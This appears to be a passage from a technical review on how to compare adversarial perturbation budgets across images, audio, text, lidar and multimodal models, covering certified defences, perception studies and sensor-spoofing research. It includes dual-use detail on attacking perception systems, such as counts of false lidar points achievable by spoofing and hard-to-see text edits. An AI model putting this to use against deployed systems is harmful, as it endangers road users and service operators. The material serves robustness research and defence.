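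MMCert only just passes. A gap of 0.78 requires at least 99 of the 100 votes, so more than 40% of the clips must have received that many. If the attacker could modify nine elements in each modality, the required gap would be 0.86, no clip could pass, and the comparison would show a tie at zero.

The table also shows that MMCert's lower threshold comes entirely from the audio. Randomized ablation keeps about 4 image frames on average and MMCert keeps 5, so randomized ablation is more likely to miss the changed ones. But it keeps about 3,000 audio samples, three times as many as MMCert. Wang, Fu and colleagues say MMCert also does better because its subsamples vary less. Randomized ablation keeps no image frames in about 1.6% of its draws, and the model then has to classify the emotion from sound alone.

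### Ten image frames or 42 audio samples

The same count allows a much larger change to the video than to the audio. Eight image frames are 7.4% of the video and last about a quarter of a second, while eight audio samples are 0.01% of the sound and last less than half a millisecond. The attacker may also replace each image frame with any picture, whereas an audio sample is a single number.

With 100 unanimous votes, MMCert covers these changes:

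| Change | Share of the modality | Duration | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 image frames, clean audio | 9.3% | 0.33 s | yes |
| 11 image frames, clean audio | 10.2% | 0.37 s | no |
| 42 audio samples, clean video | 0.053% | 1.9 ms | yes |
| 43 audio samples, clean video | 0.054% | 2.0 ms | no |
| 1 image frame and 794 audio samples | about 1% of each | 0.03 s and 36 ms | no |

Under the same certificate for the same clip, audio looks four times better protected than video if we count the elements an attacker may change. If we instead measure those elements as a share of the total in each modality, video looks about 175 times better protected than audio.

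If the attacker could change 1% of the elements in each modality, no prediction could be certified. A subsample of 1,000 audio samples would avoid all 794 changed samples only about once in 25,000 draws, so almost every vote could change. More votes would help little, because the gap can never exceed 1. Even with unlimited unanimous votes, the certificate would cover at most 13 changed image frames or 54 changed audio samples.

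If the votes are unanimous, the subsample sizes alone determine these limits. The certificate then covers ten image frames or 42 audio samples whether the model recognizes emotions mainly from faces or from voices, so the limits don't show which modality the model relies on.

### Subsample sizes as exchange rates

When the changes and the subsamples are both small compared with the input, the chance of missing every change is approximately

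O ≈ exp( −Σ r_i · k_i / n_i ).

Each changed element in modality i therefore has a weight of k_i/n_i, the share of that modality that the defense keeps. On RAVDESS, an image frame has a weight of 5/108 and an audio sample has a weight of 1,000/79,380, so changing one image frame counts as much as changing 3.7 audio samples. The designer sets this ratio by choosing k₁ and k₂.

An experiment with KITTI Road, a dataset for finding the drivable area in street scenes, shows the effect. The model receives a camera image and a depth image of 465,750 pixels each. Wang, Fu and colleagues kept 10,000 pixels in total, split between camera and depth in the ratios 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1. When the attacker could change equally many pixels in both images, the three splits performed about equally well. When the attacker could change more depth pixels than camera pixels, keeping fewer depth pixels gave better certificates,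 and the advantage grew as the attack shifted further toward depth.

The approximation predicts this. Because both images have the same number of pixels, the total price is proportional to k₁r₁ + k₂r₂:

| Pixels kept (camera, depth) | r changes in each image | r camera and 4r depth changes | 4r camera and r depth changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 10,000r | 25,000r | 25,000r |
| 7,500 and 2,500 | 10,000r | 17,500r | 32,500r |
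| 9,000 and 1,000 | 10,000r | 13,000r | 37,000r |

The split of kept pixels that gives the best certificate against changes to the depth image gives the worst against changes to the camera image, so the designer has to guess how the attacker will divide the changes. For tests with more camera changes than depth changes, the researchers switched to keeping 4,000 camera pixels and 6,000 depth pixels. They recommend keeping fewer elements from the modality that the attacker can change more, as long as accuracy on clean inputs does not drop.

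They also describe KITTI as allowing a direct comparison of the attacker's capability on camera and depth images, because both have the same number of pixels. Changing the same number of pixels in each therefore also changes the same share of each image. But a camera pixel holds three colour values while a depth pixel holds one distance, and an attacker needs different means to change them in the real world.

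The designer also chooses what counts as one element. On RAVDESS, the 79,380 audio samples can be divided into 108 blocks of 735, each lasting as long as one image frame. If the defense kept 5 blocks instead of 1,000 separate samples, the certificate would cover changes to 10 blocks, or 7,350 consecutive samples. Video and audio would then look equally well protected by count, share and duration. However, an attacker could exceed this guarantee by changing just one sample in each of 11 blocks, whereas the original certificate covers changes to any 42 samples. The model might also recognize emotions less accurately from five short blocks, which nobody has tested.

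### Adding, deleting and modifying

The required gap also depends on whether the attacker modifies, deletes or adds elements. If the attacker only deletes elements, every subsample of the shortened input was already a possible subsample of the original, so the required gap falls to 1 − O, half the gap required for modification. If the attacker only adds elements, the gap must be at least 1/R − 1, where R is the chance that a subsample of the enlarged input contains none of the additions.

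With ten changes in each modality of a RAVDESS clip, these conditions give:

| Operation | Gap needed | Certified accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|
| Modify 10 and 10 | 0.93 | 0% |
| Add 10 and 10 | 0.78 | more than 40% |
| Delete 10 and 10 | 0.46 | more than 60% |

Adding ten elements to each modality requires the same gap as modifying eight in each, and the reported accuracy is above 40% in both cases. Modification is the strongest attack because it removes an original element and adds one the attacker chooses. A budget that counts a modification as one change therefore allows more modifications than a budget of the same size that counts it as a deletion plus an addition.

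### When the evidence is in one place

MMCert works best when the evidence for the right answer is spread over many elements, so that a small subsample still contains some of it. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of subsampling on text tokens and image patches in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, which presents their own certificate for token edits combined with image noise. They selected about 100 examples from Hateful Memes in which the picture and the caption are harmless separately but hateful together.

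Subsampling certified none of the examples. The average probability that the model still called a meme unsafe was 12.0% when the defense kept half of the elements, 5.6% when it kept a fifth and 1.8% when it kept a twentieth. Keeping the whole image and a fifth of the text, or the reverse, did not help. Subsampling failed because the critical word and the critical part of the picture both have to be kept. If the defense keeps half of each modality, it keeps both only a quarter of the time.

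Subsampling appears to have faced a far higher probability threshold in this test than Delattre and colleagues used for their own method, but a lower threshold would not have helped the average example. If the defense keeps a share ρ of the tokens, one changed token appears in a share ρ of the subsamples and could change all of those votes. At every share tested, ρ was larger than the average probability of an unsafe verdict. When ρ was 50%, for example, that probability was only 12.0%.

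### Counting edits in text

In text, the number of changes depends on how one counts them. The Hamming distance compares two texts position by position and counts mismatches. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. "The film was very good" and "film was very good indeed" differ in all five positions, but one deletion and one insertion turn the first into the second. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that sequences of any length can likewise differ at every position and have a Levenshtein distance of only 2. It also gives a version of the Levenshtein distance divided by the length, which turns the count into a share.

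The direction of the edits also matters, because a deployed system receives only the text that the attacker has already altered. As Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, a certificate computed on that text must cover the edits that lead back to the original. To protect against three inserted tokens, it must tolerate three deletions.

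Recent certificates for text use the same kind of voting as MMCert. *AdaptDel* builds on CERT-ED, which deletes each word with a fixed probability p before every vote. If the attacker substitutes r words, the chance of deleting all of them is p^r. This chance serves as O, so the certificate again needs a gap of 2(1 − O). The gap cannot exceed 1, so O must be at least 0.5. When p is 90%, O is 0.53 for six substitutions and 0.48 for seven, so the certificate can cover at most six substituted words, whether the text has 50 words or 1,000.

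*AdaptDel* raises the deletion rate for texts of above-average length, so that the expected number of remaining words stays fixed. On IMDB film reviews, which average 231 words, one setting leaves about 23. For longer reviews, the certified limit then grows nearly in proportion to length, to 14 substitutions in a review of 500 words and 29 in one of 1,000, just under 3% of the text in both cases. Shorter texts keep the 90% deletion rate and therefore the limit of six words.

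A further variant, AdaptDel+, tunes the number of remaining words for each range of lengths. These are the average numbers of word edits that the certificates cover, with a misclassified text counting as zero:

| Dataset | Task | Average words | CERT-ED | AdaptDel+ | AdaptDel+ as share of average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | star rating of a review | 134 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.6% |
| IMDB | positive or negative review | 231 | 2.35 | 2.77 | 1.2% |
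| SpamAssassin | spam or ordinary email | 228 | 5.03 | 12.35 | 5.4% |
| LUN | detecting unreliable news | 270 | 4.94 | 10.69 | 4.0% |

IMDB reviews and SpamAssassin emails have nearly the same average length, but the certificates for email cover more than four times as many edits. Spam probably contains many words that identify it as spam, so the model can lose most of them and still classify the email correctly, while the sentiment of a review may depend on a few words.

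*AdaptDel* also measures a certificate by how many different texts it covers, which makes certificates for different kinds of edits easier to compare. Two certificates with nearly the same radius can cover very different numbers of texts. On SpamAssassin, the average certified radius is 5.09 words for RanMASK, an older defense that certifies only substitutions, and 5.03 words for CERT-ED. The median number of texts covered is about 15 times as high for CERT-ED, because its edits include insertions and deletions.

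### Characters, words and sentences

LipsLev, the method in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, counts character edits. As in the earlier bounds for fusion models, the certified number of edits is the predicted class's lead divided by a Lipschitz constant, rounded down. Here the constant is the most that one character edit can change that lead. On AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, a small convolutional model classified 74.80% of the clean texts correctly. LipsLev certified 38.80% of the texts at one character edit and 13.93% at two.

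The true robustness is higher than the certified accuracy. In an exhaustive test of single-character edits, with up to 85,686 variants of one text, 62.07% of the texts survived every edit. Exhaustive search was too slow for two edits, but 46.47% survived the strongest attack tried. Certified accuracies in different modalities can therefore differ partly because some proofs are looser than others.

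The texts that LipsLev certified at one edit were longer on average than the others, at 259 characters compared with 228. On SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, the averages were 127 and 98. The researchers suggest that changing one character is likely to alter the meaning of a longer text less.

A word budget can be converted into a character budget. A single character edit changes at most two words, for instance when an added space splits "cannot" into "can not", so a certificate for 12 word edits covers at least six character edits. The reverse conversion does not work because replacing one long word can take more than ten character edits. A certificate for two character edits therefore guarantees little against word substitutions.

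A budget of one sentence allows much more change than a budget of one word or one character. Replacing a 20-word sentence with an unrelated one can take 20 word edits, or about 100 character edits. Every certificate in the table above covers fewer edits than that on average.

### One edit can reverse the meaning

Deleting "not" from "I would not recommend this film" reverses the review, but it counts as one word edit, just like deleting "really" from "I really enjoyed this film". A certificate for one word edit guarantees that neither deletion changes the model's answer, so the model must be wrong about either the original or the edited version of the first review. A larger certified radius is therefore not always better for text, because it may include inputs whose true label has changed.

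Delattre and colleagues report that, on hateful memes, modifying one or two tokens is often enough to switch the model's verdict between safe and unsafe. A text-only certificate covered 1.02 tokens on average when the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, and 3.26 when the attacker could only append tokens. The averages come from differently selected examples, but a gap in this direction is plausible, since appended tokens leave the original words in place.

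Only a reader can judge whether an edited caption is still hateful, because the model's verdict may not match the caption's meaning. *AdaptDel* acknowledges that edit distance is only a syntactic proxy for similarity of meaning. Small edits change the right answer less often in images and audio, where changing a single pixel or sample almost never does so. A budget of one element may therefore be too large for a sentence, even though it is negligible to a person looking at a photograph.

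## Matching budgets by what people notice and understand

Another way to compare budgets is to treat two as equal when people detect their changes equally often. This fits the usual reason for keeping attacks small, which is to get them past a human. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, call that human the "inspector", who looks for suspicious inputs before they reach the classifier.

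### Setting ε with a detection experiment

The just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that a person can detect. People's answers vary from trial to trial, so researchers usually define it as the change that people detect half the time. To measure it, an experimenter presents pairs of images or recordings and asks whether the two are the same or different. Some pairs should be identical, because people sometimes report differences that do not exist. If people answer "different" to a share f of the identical pairs and a share h of the altered ones, a common correction puts the share of real detections at

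p = (h − f) / (1 − f).

The experimenter raises the strength of the change until p reaches 0.5 and uses that strength as ε. Suppose f is 10% for both images and sound, which puts the threshold at 55% "different" answers. If viewers reach 55% when pixel values change by 3 levels, and listeners when samples change by 120 on the 16-bit scale, the budgets are 3/255 and 120. One brightness level then corresponds to 40 sample units. The budgets match only at the chosen detection rate. If detection rises more steeply with strength for sound than for images, budgets that match at 50% will not match at 5%, and an attacker may care more about the 5% rate.

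*A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences* (2020) describes an experiment in which crowd workers heard a reference recording and an altered one, then judged whether the two were exactly the same. The strength of the change could vary from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for values near the point where listeners begin to notice the change, because obvious answers provide little information.

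Without such tests, the word "imperceptible" can mislead. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) used a masking threshold, the level below which louder sounds at nearby frequencies hide a quieter one. Listeners still reported noise in 83% of the examples meant to be both robust and imperceptible, and in 6% of the clean recordings. Correcting for those false alarms gives a detection rate of 82%, which puts the noise well above the JND.

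For many sensations, the just-noticeable difference (JND) is a roughly constant proportion of the original strength. This is Weber's law, and it gives some support to relative budgets. For loudness, the JND is about 1 dB, or 12% of the amplitude, but that figure applies to turning a sound up or down. An added hiss with 12% of the recording's amplitude is only 18 dB quieter than the recording and is easy to hear.

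### How well norms follow perception

Sen and colleagues tested whether any L-p norm could stand in for such an experiment. Participants used arrow keys to strengthen a change to one of three photographs and stopped when they first noticed a difference. There were ten kinds of change, and 42 of the 68 participants passed the attention checks. If a norm matched perception, every just noticeable change to the same photograph would have the same size. These are some of the median thresholds, with the last two converted from L2 norms:

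| Photograph | Change | Typical change per altered value, in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 red values at random places | 62 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Macaw | every value moved towards mid-grey | 8.5 |
| Macaw | PGD perturbation | 2.0 |

The two changes to the cat show that no L-p norm fully matches what people notice. Both alter 288 values, so at equal strength they have the same size in any L-p norm, yet people noticed the change around the eyes much sooner. The L3 norm came closest to matching perception, but its values still varied widely.

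On a photograph of a panda, the median threshold for noticing an FGSM perturbation is about four levels per colour value, so the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would be just noticeable on this image. Thresholds in practice are probably higher, because participants could always return to the original picture, which a real inspector may not have.

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is hard to see but has a large L-p norm, while a change with a small norm can greatly alter what people perceive. Measures based on perception may better reflect what people notice. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) includes CIEDE2000, a colour-difference scale on which values below 1 are invisible and values from 1 to 2 are visible on close examination. But CIEDE2000 compares individual colours, so it can't account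 for how much changes around the eyes stand out.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS, a distance between the features that a neural network computes from two images. LPIPS with AlexNet features had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of participants who called an attacked image different from the original, and it matched their judgments more closely than the L2 norm did. The study also compared attacks at equal perceptibility, which is the proposed way of matching budgets, applied only to images.

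Distances measured in the features of the attacked network exaggerate how visible an attack is, because the attack is designed to move those features. Sen and colleagues measured distances in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, which their attacks targeted. On the macaw image, a just noticeable PGD perturbation had a distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for scattered red values.

In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) collected judgments from 200 volunteers on 18,000 pairs of music clips. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with listeners' ratings and 0.26 with their choices between two altered versions. On those choices, the best existing measure reached 0.44 and their own model reached 0.65. The signal-to-noise ratio probably did worse because the clips included changes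 of pitch and speed as well as added noise. Playing a clip slightly faster misaligns the whole waveform, so the ratio is poor even if the music sounds nearly the same. The ratio might match listeners' judgments better on clips with only added noise.

A test can also measure audibility instead of using it to set the budget. In *Dompteur* (2021), a study of a defended speech recognizer, listeners ranked the sound quality of successful attacks on the defended and undefended systems. The researchers concluded that the defense forces attacks into the audible range. This comparison doesn't require a fixed ε, but it matters only if someone checks the audio and would object to the noise.

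### The same ε in three kinds of medical image

Even among images, the same ε can be more visible in one kind than in another. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked classifiers for photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph-node tissue. At ε = 0.02, the perturbation was subtle but already visible in the X-rays, and almost imperceptible in the other two kinds of image. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so this budget allows a change of about 2.5 brightness levels on a 0–255 scale.

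The attacker had no access to the target and made the perturbations using a separate model. The table gives the target's AUC under FGSM attacks. AUC is the probability that the target scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| ε | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
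| 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

At a common ε of 0.01, the X-ray classifier has a lower AUC than the tissue classifier. But suppose a change of 0.01 in an X-ray is as visible as a change of 0.03 in a tissue image. Matching the budgets by visibility would then give AUCs of 0.61 for X-rays and 0.45 for tissue, so the tissue classifier would look weaker.

Bortsova and colleagues conclude that it is hard to compare how easily systems can be attacked across applications, because the same ε may be more visible where it is more effective. This is their objection to an earlier claim that medical systems are easier to attack than systems for everyday photographs. Their own evidence on visibility is limited, since the first authors judged a subset of the images themselves. They also computed structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of image quality, but it has no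 accepted threshold for visibility. They recommend tuning ε to each image type and consider a blinded study with medical experts the best way to judge visibility.

Their main experiments nevertheless used 0.02 for all three kinds of image, the largest value that stayed subtle in every one. This does not make the attacks equally visible, since larger perturbations to retina and tissue images would still pass inspection.

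### Thresholds measured on a model

A detection threshold can also come from a model. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the smallest change in an input that a large multimodal model (a language model that also accepts images or other inputs) can detect. The researchers gave each model a clean image and a distorted copy and asked, for example, whether there was any noticeable difference in contrast. They raised the distortion level until the model answered yes and kept answering yes at the next two levels. They used a language-inference model to filter out answers that contradicted their own explanations.

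They tested 20 models and 12 people. The table converts some of their results into the root-mean-square change in pixel values, in brightness levels:

| Distortion | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.2 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 15 |
| Lower brightness | 11 | 30 | 28 | 54 |
| Blur | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| JPEG compression | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 19 |

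The human thresholds resemble those for the macaw image, where people noticed a PGD perturbation at 2.0 levels and a shift of every value at 8.5. People detected much weaker noise than the models did, but GPT-4o and Gemini detected slightly weaker JPEG compression than people did. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may have lower thresholds.

Chen, Tian and colleagues extended the idea to text, using 1,000 questions of more than 20 words each. They defined the perturbation level as the proportion of characters altered, the proportion of words replaced, or the length of inserted random strings relative to the text, and measured how often each model's answer changed. GPT-4o changed more than 30% of its answers under all three kinds of edit, and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed the fewest. Over some ranges, raising the level barely affected how often answers changed, which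 the researchers take as evidence that a JND exists for text too.

These thresholds may help engineers compress images, but they cannot also serve as neutral budgets for testing the same model. In the text experiment, the threshold depends on when the model's answer changes, which is also what a robustness test measures. If the budget is the smallest change that alters the answer, the smallest successful attack equals the budget for every modality and model, so the comparison cannot show any difference between them.

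Asking the model whether it notices a difference avoids the exact tie, but the budget still depends on the model being tested. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would face twice as much noise as GPT-4o because it is worse at noticing noise. A defense that halved a model's sensitivity to every change would double both the smallest successful attack and the budget, so the score would not show its benefit. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny did not notice most distortions even at the highest level, so its budget would have no upper limit. More than 80% of the replies from its model family were invalid, so its threshold also reflects failures to give valid answers.

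A change can also affect a model's answers without the model reporting it. Chen, Tian and colleagues compressed images to about Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average JPEG threshold, and in 12 of the 14 categories its answers to ordinary questions changed 16% of the time on average. Human thresholds have the advantage that training a model does not change them.

### Asking whether people can still do the task

In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) asked people whether they could still do the task, not whether they noticed a change. Their framework, MoST, compares image-only, text-only and joint changes. The vision language model receives a picture and a prompt and has to draw boxes around the named objects. MoST can alter the picture in 12 ways, including blur, fog and cut-out patches, and the prompt in eight, including misspellings,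 synonyms and irrelevant text.

Each kind of change has a severity between 0 and 1, and the severities in an attack may add up to at most 1. An evolutionary search starts with 50 candidates and runs for up to 100 generations, looking for small changes that make the boxes worse. The score for the boxes is their overlap with the correct ones, the shared area divided by the total area covered. Only inputs with an overlap of at least 0.5 enter the test. The search stops early when three conditions hold:

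- The overlap is at most 0.25.
- The root-mean-square pixel change is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The cosine distance between embeddings of the old and new prompts is at most 0.3.

The pixel limit is 25.5 brightness levels, more than ten times the human threshold for noise given in the previous table, so many of these changes must be plainly visible.

Weissl and colleagues caution that image and text severities are not equivalent. In a joint attack, however, one unit of blur severity costs as much as one unit of synonym severity, so the shared limit still sets an exchange rate. On photographs with a single object, the search made the models fail on these shares of inputs, counting wrong boxes, empty answers and unreadable output:

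| Model | Image only | Text only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 84.6% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.1% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Nemotron3 Nano Omni-30B | 20.8% | 100% | 84.4% |

Qwen and Nemotron look far more vulnerable to text attacks than to other kinds, while Kimi and InternVL fail under every kind of attack. Most of Kimi's failures were unreadable output, and excluding them lowers its failure rates to 11.5%, 15.4% and 7.7%. The search for joint attacks on Nemotron must have missed some, because a joint attacker may use its whole budget on text and so should succeed at least as often as a text-only attacker.

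Weissl and colleagues rank all three kinds of attack on one scale by multiplying the relative loss in overlap by one minus the average size of the changes. They measure size as one minus a structural similarity score for images, and as a normalized edit distance for text. The average covers only the modalities that the attacker changed, which favours joint attacks because adding a small change in a second modality can lower the average. On Qwen's single-object photographs, text-only attacks had an average edit distance of 0.352, and the image changes in joint attacks averaged 0.042. If a text edit of 0.352 destroys the overlap completely, it scores 0.648. Adding an unnecessary image change of 0.042 raises the score to 0.803, although the attacker has changed more. Joint attacks also needed significantly smaller text edits than text-only attacks in 12 of 16 combinations of model and scene,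 a finding that does not depend on the average.

In the human study, 62 paid participants each saw 48 altered inputs, for a total of 2,976 assessments. They could draw the boxes or reject the task as unclear. They accepted between 60.2% and 75.9% of the inputs, depending on the targeted model. When they accepted, their average overlap was 0.467 to 0.540, compared with 0.012 to 0.243 for the models. Unintelligible inputs therefore don't explain most of the models' failures.

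The study is weaker as evidence about individual inputs. The agreement score was 0.2, so with two possible outcomes, two participants agreed about 60% of the time. Weissl and colleagues also report no acceptance rate for unaltered inputs. The prompt is a request for coordinates in a data format, which could confuse people even without an attack.

Participants rejected 21.6% of Qwen's cases for an unclear prompt and 11.5% for an unclear image. The search may therefore have damaged the prompts more than the images, which could partly explain Qwen's apparent weakness on text. A fairer comparison would lower the text severity until people rejected both kinds of change equally often, and then repeat the attacks.

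### When nobody is looking

Matching budgets by how often people detect the perturbation makes little sense for some modalities. A raw lidar scan is a list of coordinates, which people don't normally look at. A program can draw it on a screen, but then the detection rate depends on the viewing angle, the colours and the size of the dots. Sensor noise may be a better basis for comparison for lidar.

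Text has the opposite problem, because a reader who sees both versions side by side will notice almost any changed word, so the budget for ordinary edits would be zero. But MoST's character edits include zero-width characters and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. Readers may miss these no matter how many there are, so a rule based on detection alone would not limit them. Readers who don't have the original may also miss a fluent synonym, so the budget also depends on whether they can compare the two versions.

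Many attackers do not need to hide their perturbations from people. Bortsova and colleagues describe health-care fraud by people who work inside the system, and say that the right ε depends partly on whether a human is likely to inspect the image. If software approves insurance claims automatically, the attacker has no need to keep the noise invisible. *WaveGuard* raised the audio budget to 4,000, eight times a level that it calls fairly perceptible, to find where each defense failed.

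### Preserved meaning as the standard

The best reply to these cases is that an attack should preserve the meaning of the input, whether or not people notice the change. A model's answer counts as an error only if the correct answer hasn't changed. Imperceptible changes preserve meaning, but noticeable ones can too, such as replacing a word with a synonym or adding audible hiss to a recording. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) defines an attack on speech recognition as one that makes the model transcribe a recording incorrectly while people still transcribe it correctly. Bortsova and colleagues likewise define adversarial attacks as changes that aim to preserve content, such as whether an image shows disease.

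Requiring a perturbation to preserve meaning doesn't by itself limit its size. A photograph of a different cat is still a photograph of a cat. If only the label had to stay the same, an attacker could replace every cat picture with a single one that the model gets wrong, bringing robust accuracy on cats to zero. The tester therefore also has to limit the kinds of change, as MoST does. The perturbed input must also keep the evidence for the right answer. Deleting every lidar point on a car leaves the car on the road, but no model could find it from the scan alone.

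For a given kind of change, researchers can set ε at the strength where an agreed share of people no longer give the right answer. This may give a different exchange rate from the one based on detection. With the earlier detection thresholds of 3 brightness levels and 120 sample units, one level is worth 40 sample units. If half of all people fail at the task at 60 levels and 6,000 units, one level is worth 100. The choice can change which modality a model seems less robust in. Suppose a model fails at 24 levels in images and 1,200 units in sound. It seems less robust in images when measured in JNDs, because it fails at 8 JNDs there and 10 in sound. But it fails at 40% of the human failure threshold in images and only 20% in sound, so by that measure it seems less robust in sound.

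## Matching budgets by physical quantities in camera, lidar and radar systems

Human judgement is little help with raw lidar or radar data, so researchers can instead base the budgets for a car's sensors on physical quantities. One option is to measure each change in multiples of the sensor's ordinary error, so that equal budgets allow changes that are equally unusual for a working sensor. Another is to set each budget by what an attacker could do with a given amount of equipment, time and money, so that the effort is equal across sensors. Researchers can also start from a single event, such as a car turning or somebody mounting an object on its roof, and compute its effect on every sensor. Because the changes then share a cause, researchers don't have to convert pixels into metres.

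### Pixel levels and metres

The camera and lidar experiments of Wang and colleagues have none of these links between the sensors. For the attacked sensors, their attacker solves

maximize L( f(…, xᵢ + δᵢ·mᵢ, …), y ) subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ,

where L is the loss, f the detector and y the correct answer. The mask mᵢ is 1 where the attacker may change sensor i's input and 0 elsewhere. It covers either the whole input or only the boxes around cars, which Wang and colleagues consider closer to a physical attack.

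They give no reason for their training budgets of 2 brightness levels and 0.3 m. For AVOD, another fusion detector, they halved the lidar budget to 0.15 m because lidar attacks hurt it much more. The exchange rate therefore fell from 15 cm to 7.5 cm per brightness level, although only the model had changed and the sensors and attacker were the same. Choosing a budget this way may be sensible in training, but in testing it would understate the model's weakness.

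In AVOD, lidar was the sensor more vulnerable to attack. In the early-fusion and late-fusion detectors, lidar attacks had comparatively little effect, and on the KITTI street scenes the early-fusion detector seemed to make little use of lidar. Wang and colleagues suggest that the lidar format explains the difference. AVOD receives an overhead map of the scene, which fully preserves each point's shift. The other detectors receive a depth map, and the projection and interpolation that produce it smooth away part of the shift. So even a budget in metres, which is the same physical distance on any road, can change two networks' inputs by different amounts.

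Adversarial training against attacks on one sensor usually made the detector less robust to attacks on the other. On Waymo, a driving dataset, training against attacks on the whole image cut the early-fusion detector's mean average precision on clean scenes from 0.361 to 0.200 and sharply reduced its robustness to lidar attacks. It even reduced robustness to image attacks, except at budgets so large that every version of the detector did badly. Training against attacks on the whole lidar scan reduced clean precision only to 0.301, and usually reduced robustness to image attacks by less than image training reduced robustness to lidar attacks.

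On KITTI, however, the same two budgets lowered the clean score more in lidar training (from 0.478 to 0.398) than in image training (to 0.411). Training against attacks on both sensors at once helped slightly. Restricting these joint training attacks to the car boxes nearly always worked better, even against attacks on the whole input. Wang and colleagues conclude that training against an unrealistically strong attacker makes a detector too conservative, so that it draws boxes much larger than the cars. This is a practical reason to base budgets on what can physically happen.

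### Errors that the sensor makes anyway

Suppose σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in one measurement by sensor i. A budget based on sensor error is

εᵢ = k · σᵢ,

with the same k for every sensor. If a lidar's error is 2 cm and a camera's is one brightness level, k = 3 allows 6 cm and 3 levels, so one level is worth 2 cm. The units cancel, and unlike a relative budget, the result doesn't depend on where the coordinates have their origin. The rule also differs from dividing by the standard deviation of the data, which reflects how varied the scenes are as well as how noisy the sensor is.

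*A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* uses sensor error to justify its lidar budgets but gives no formula. It lets each point move by 0.5 to 10 cm and argues that such shifts are plausible even without an attacker, because sensor errors, weather and the car's motion all distort the scan. It stops at 10 cm to avoid unrealistic shapes. Wang and colleagues' 30 cm limit applies to each coordinate, so a point can move up to 52 cm.

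At 10 cm, PGD left eight lidar detectors with between 7% and 80% of their clean precision. The weakest, PointPillar, kept 33% at 5 cm, so its score depends heavily on the lidar accuracy the tester assumes. Some of the scores are also too high. The detector SECOND kept 71% under the attack designed for it, but only 50% under perturbations made for a different detector.

The same study simulates ordinary errors by adding noise with a standard deviation of 6 cm to each coordinate. The typical displacement is then √3 × 6, or 10.4 cm. The attacker's largest budget is slightly smaller, but the attacker chooses the directions in which the points move.

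Matching the size of single errors does not account for an attacker's ability to coordinate them. If 1,000 points have independent errors of size σ, their average error is about σ/32, but an attacker can shift all of them by σ in the same direction. This difference grows with the number of measurements. A camera image has far more values than a lidar scan, so the same k allows a change to the image that is much less likely to occur by chance.

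The errors also vary with conditions. Camera noise is worse in the dark, for example, so the exchange rate between camera and lidar budgets would be different at night. Some faults have no σ, such as the points lidars lose on dark surfaces and the false ones they pick up from other cars' lidars. A budget for these faults would need to start from how often they happen.

### What an attacker's equipment can do

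An attacker can create false lidar points by firing laser pulses at the sensor. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* constrains the attack mainly by the measured ability to do this, rather than by a norm. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) sets its budget at 60 false points. The equipment used in that paper could produce about 100 points, but only 60 reliably, and the paper notes that better equipment could raise the limit.

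*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of false points created by lidar spoofing attacks rose from 10 in 2017, in what it calls the first practical attack, to 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020. The paper's own device creates more than 6,000. An attack from 2015 had already created at least 200, but could not place them closer to the lidar than the attacking device. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) reports over 16,000 with another method, but warns that such counts are comparable only when the lidar model and rotation speed are the same.

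The same detector may withstand 60 false points and fail at 6,000, so its robust accuracy can collapse when only the budget changes. Very large budgets also change what the test measures. Sato and colleagues found that an attacker with enough control over the points can make a detector report an object on the road ahead without exploiting any weakness in it. If the false points have the shape of a car, a good lidar detector should report a car, and only a model with another sensor could detect that something is wrong.

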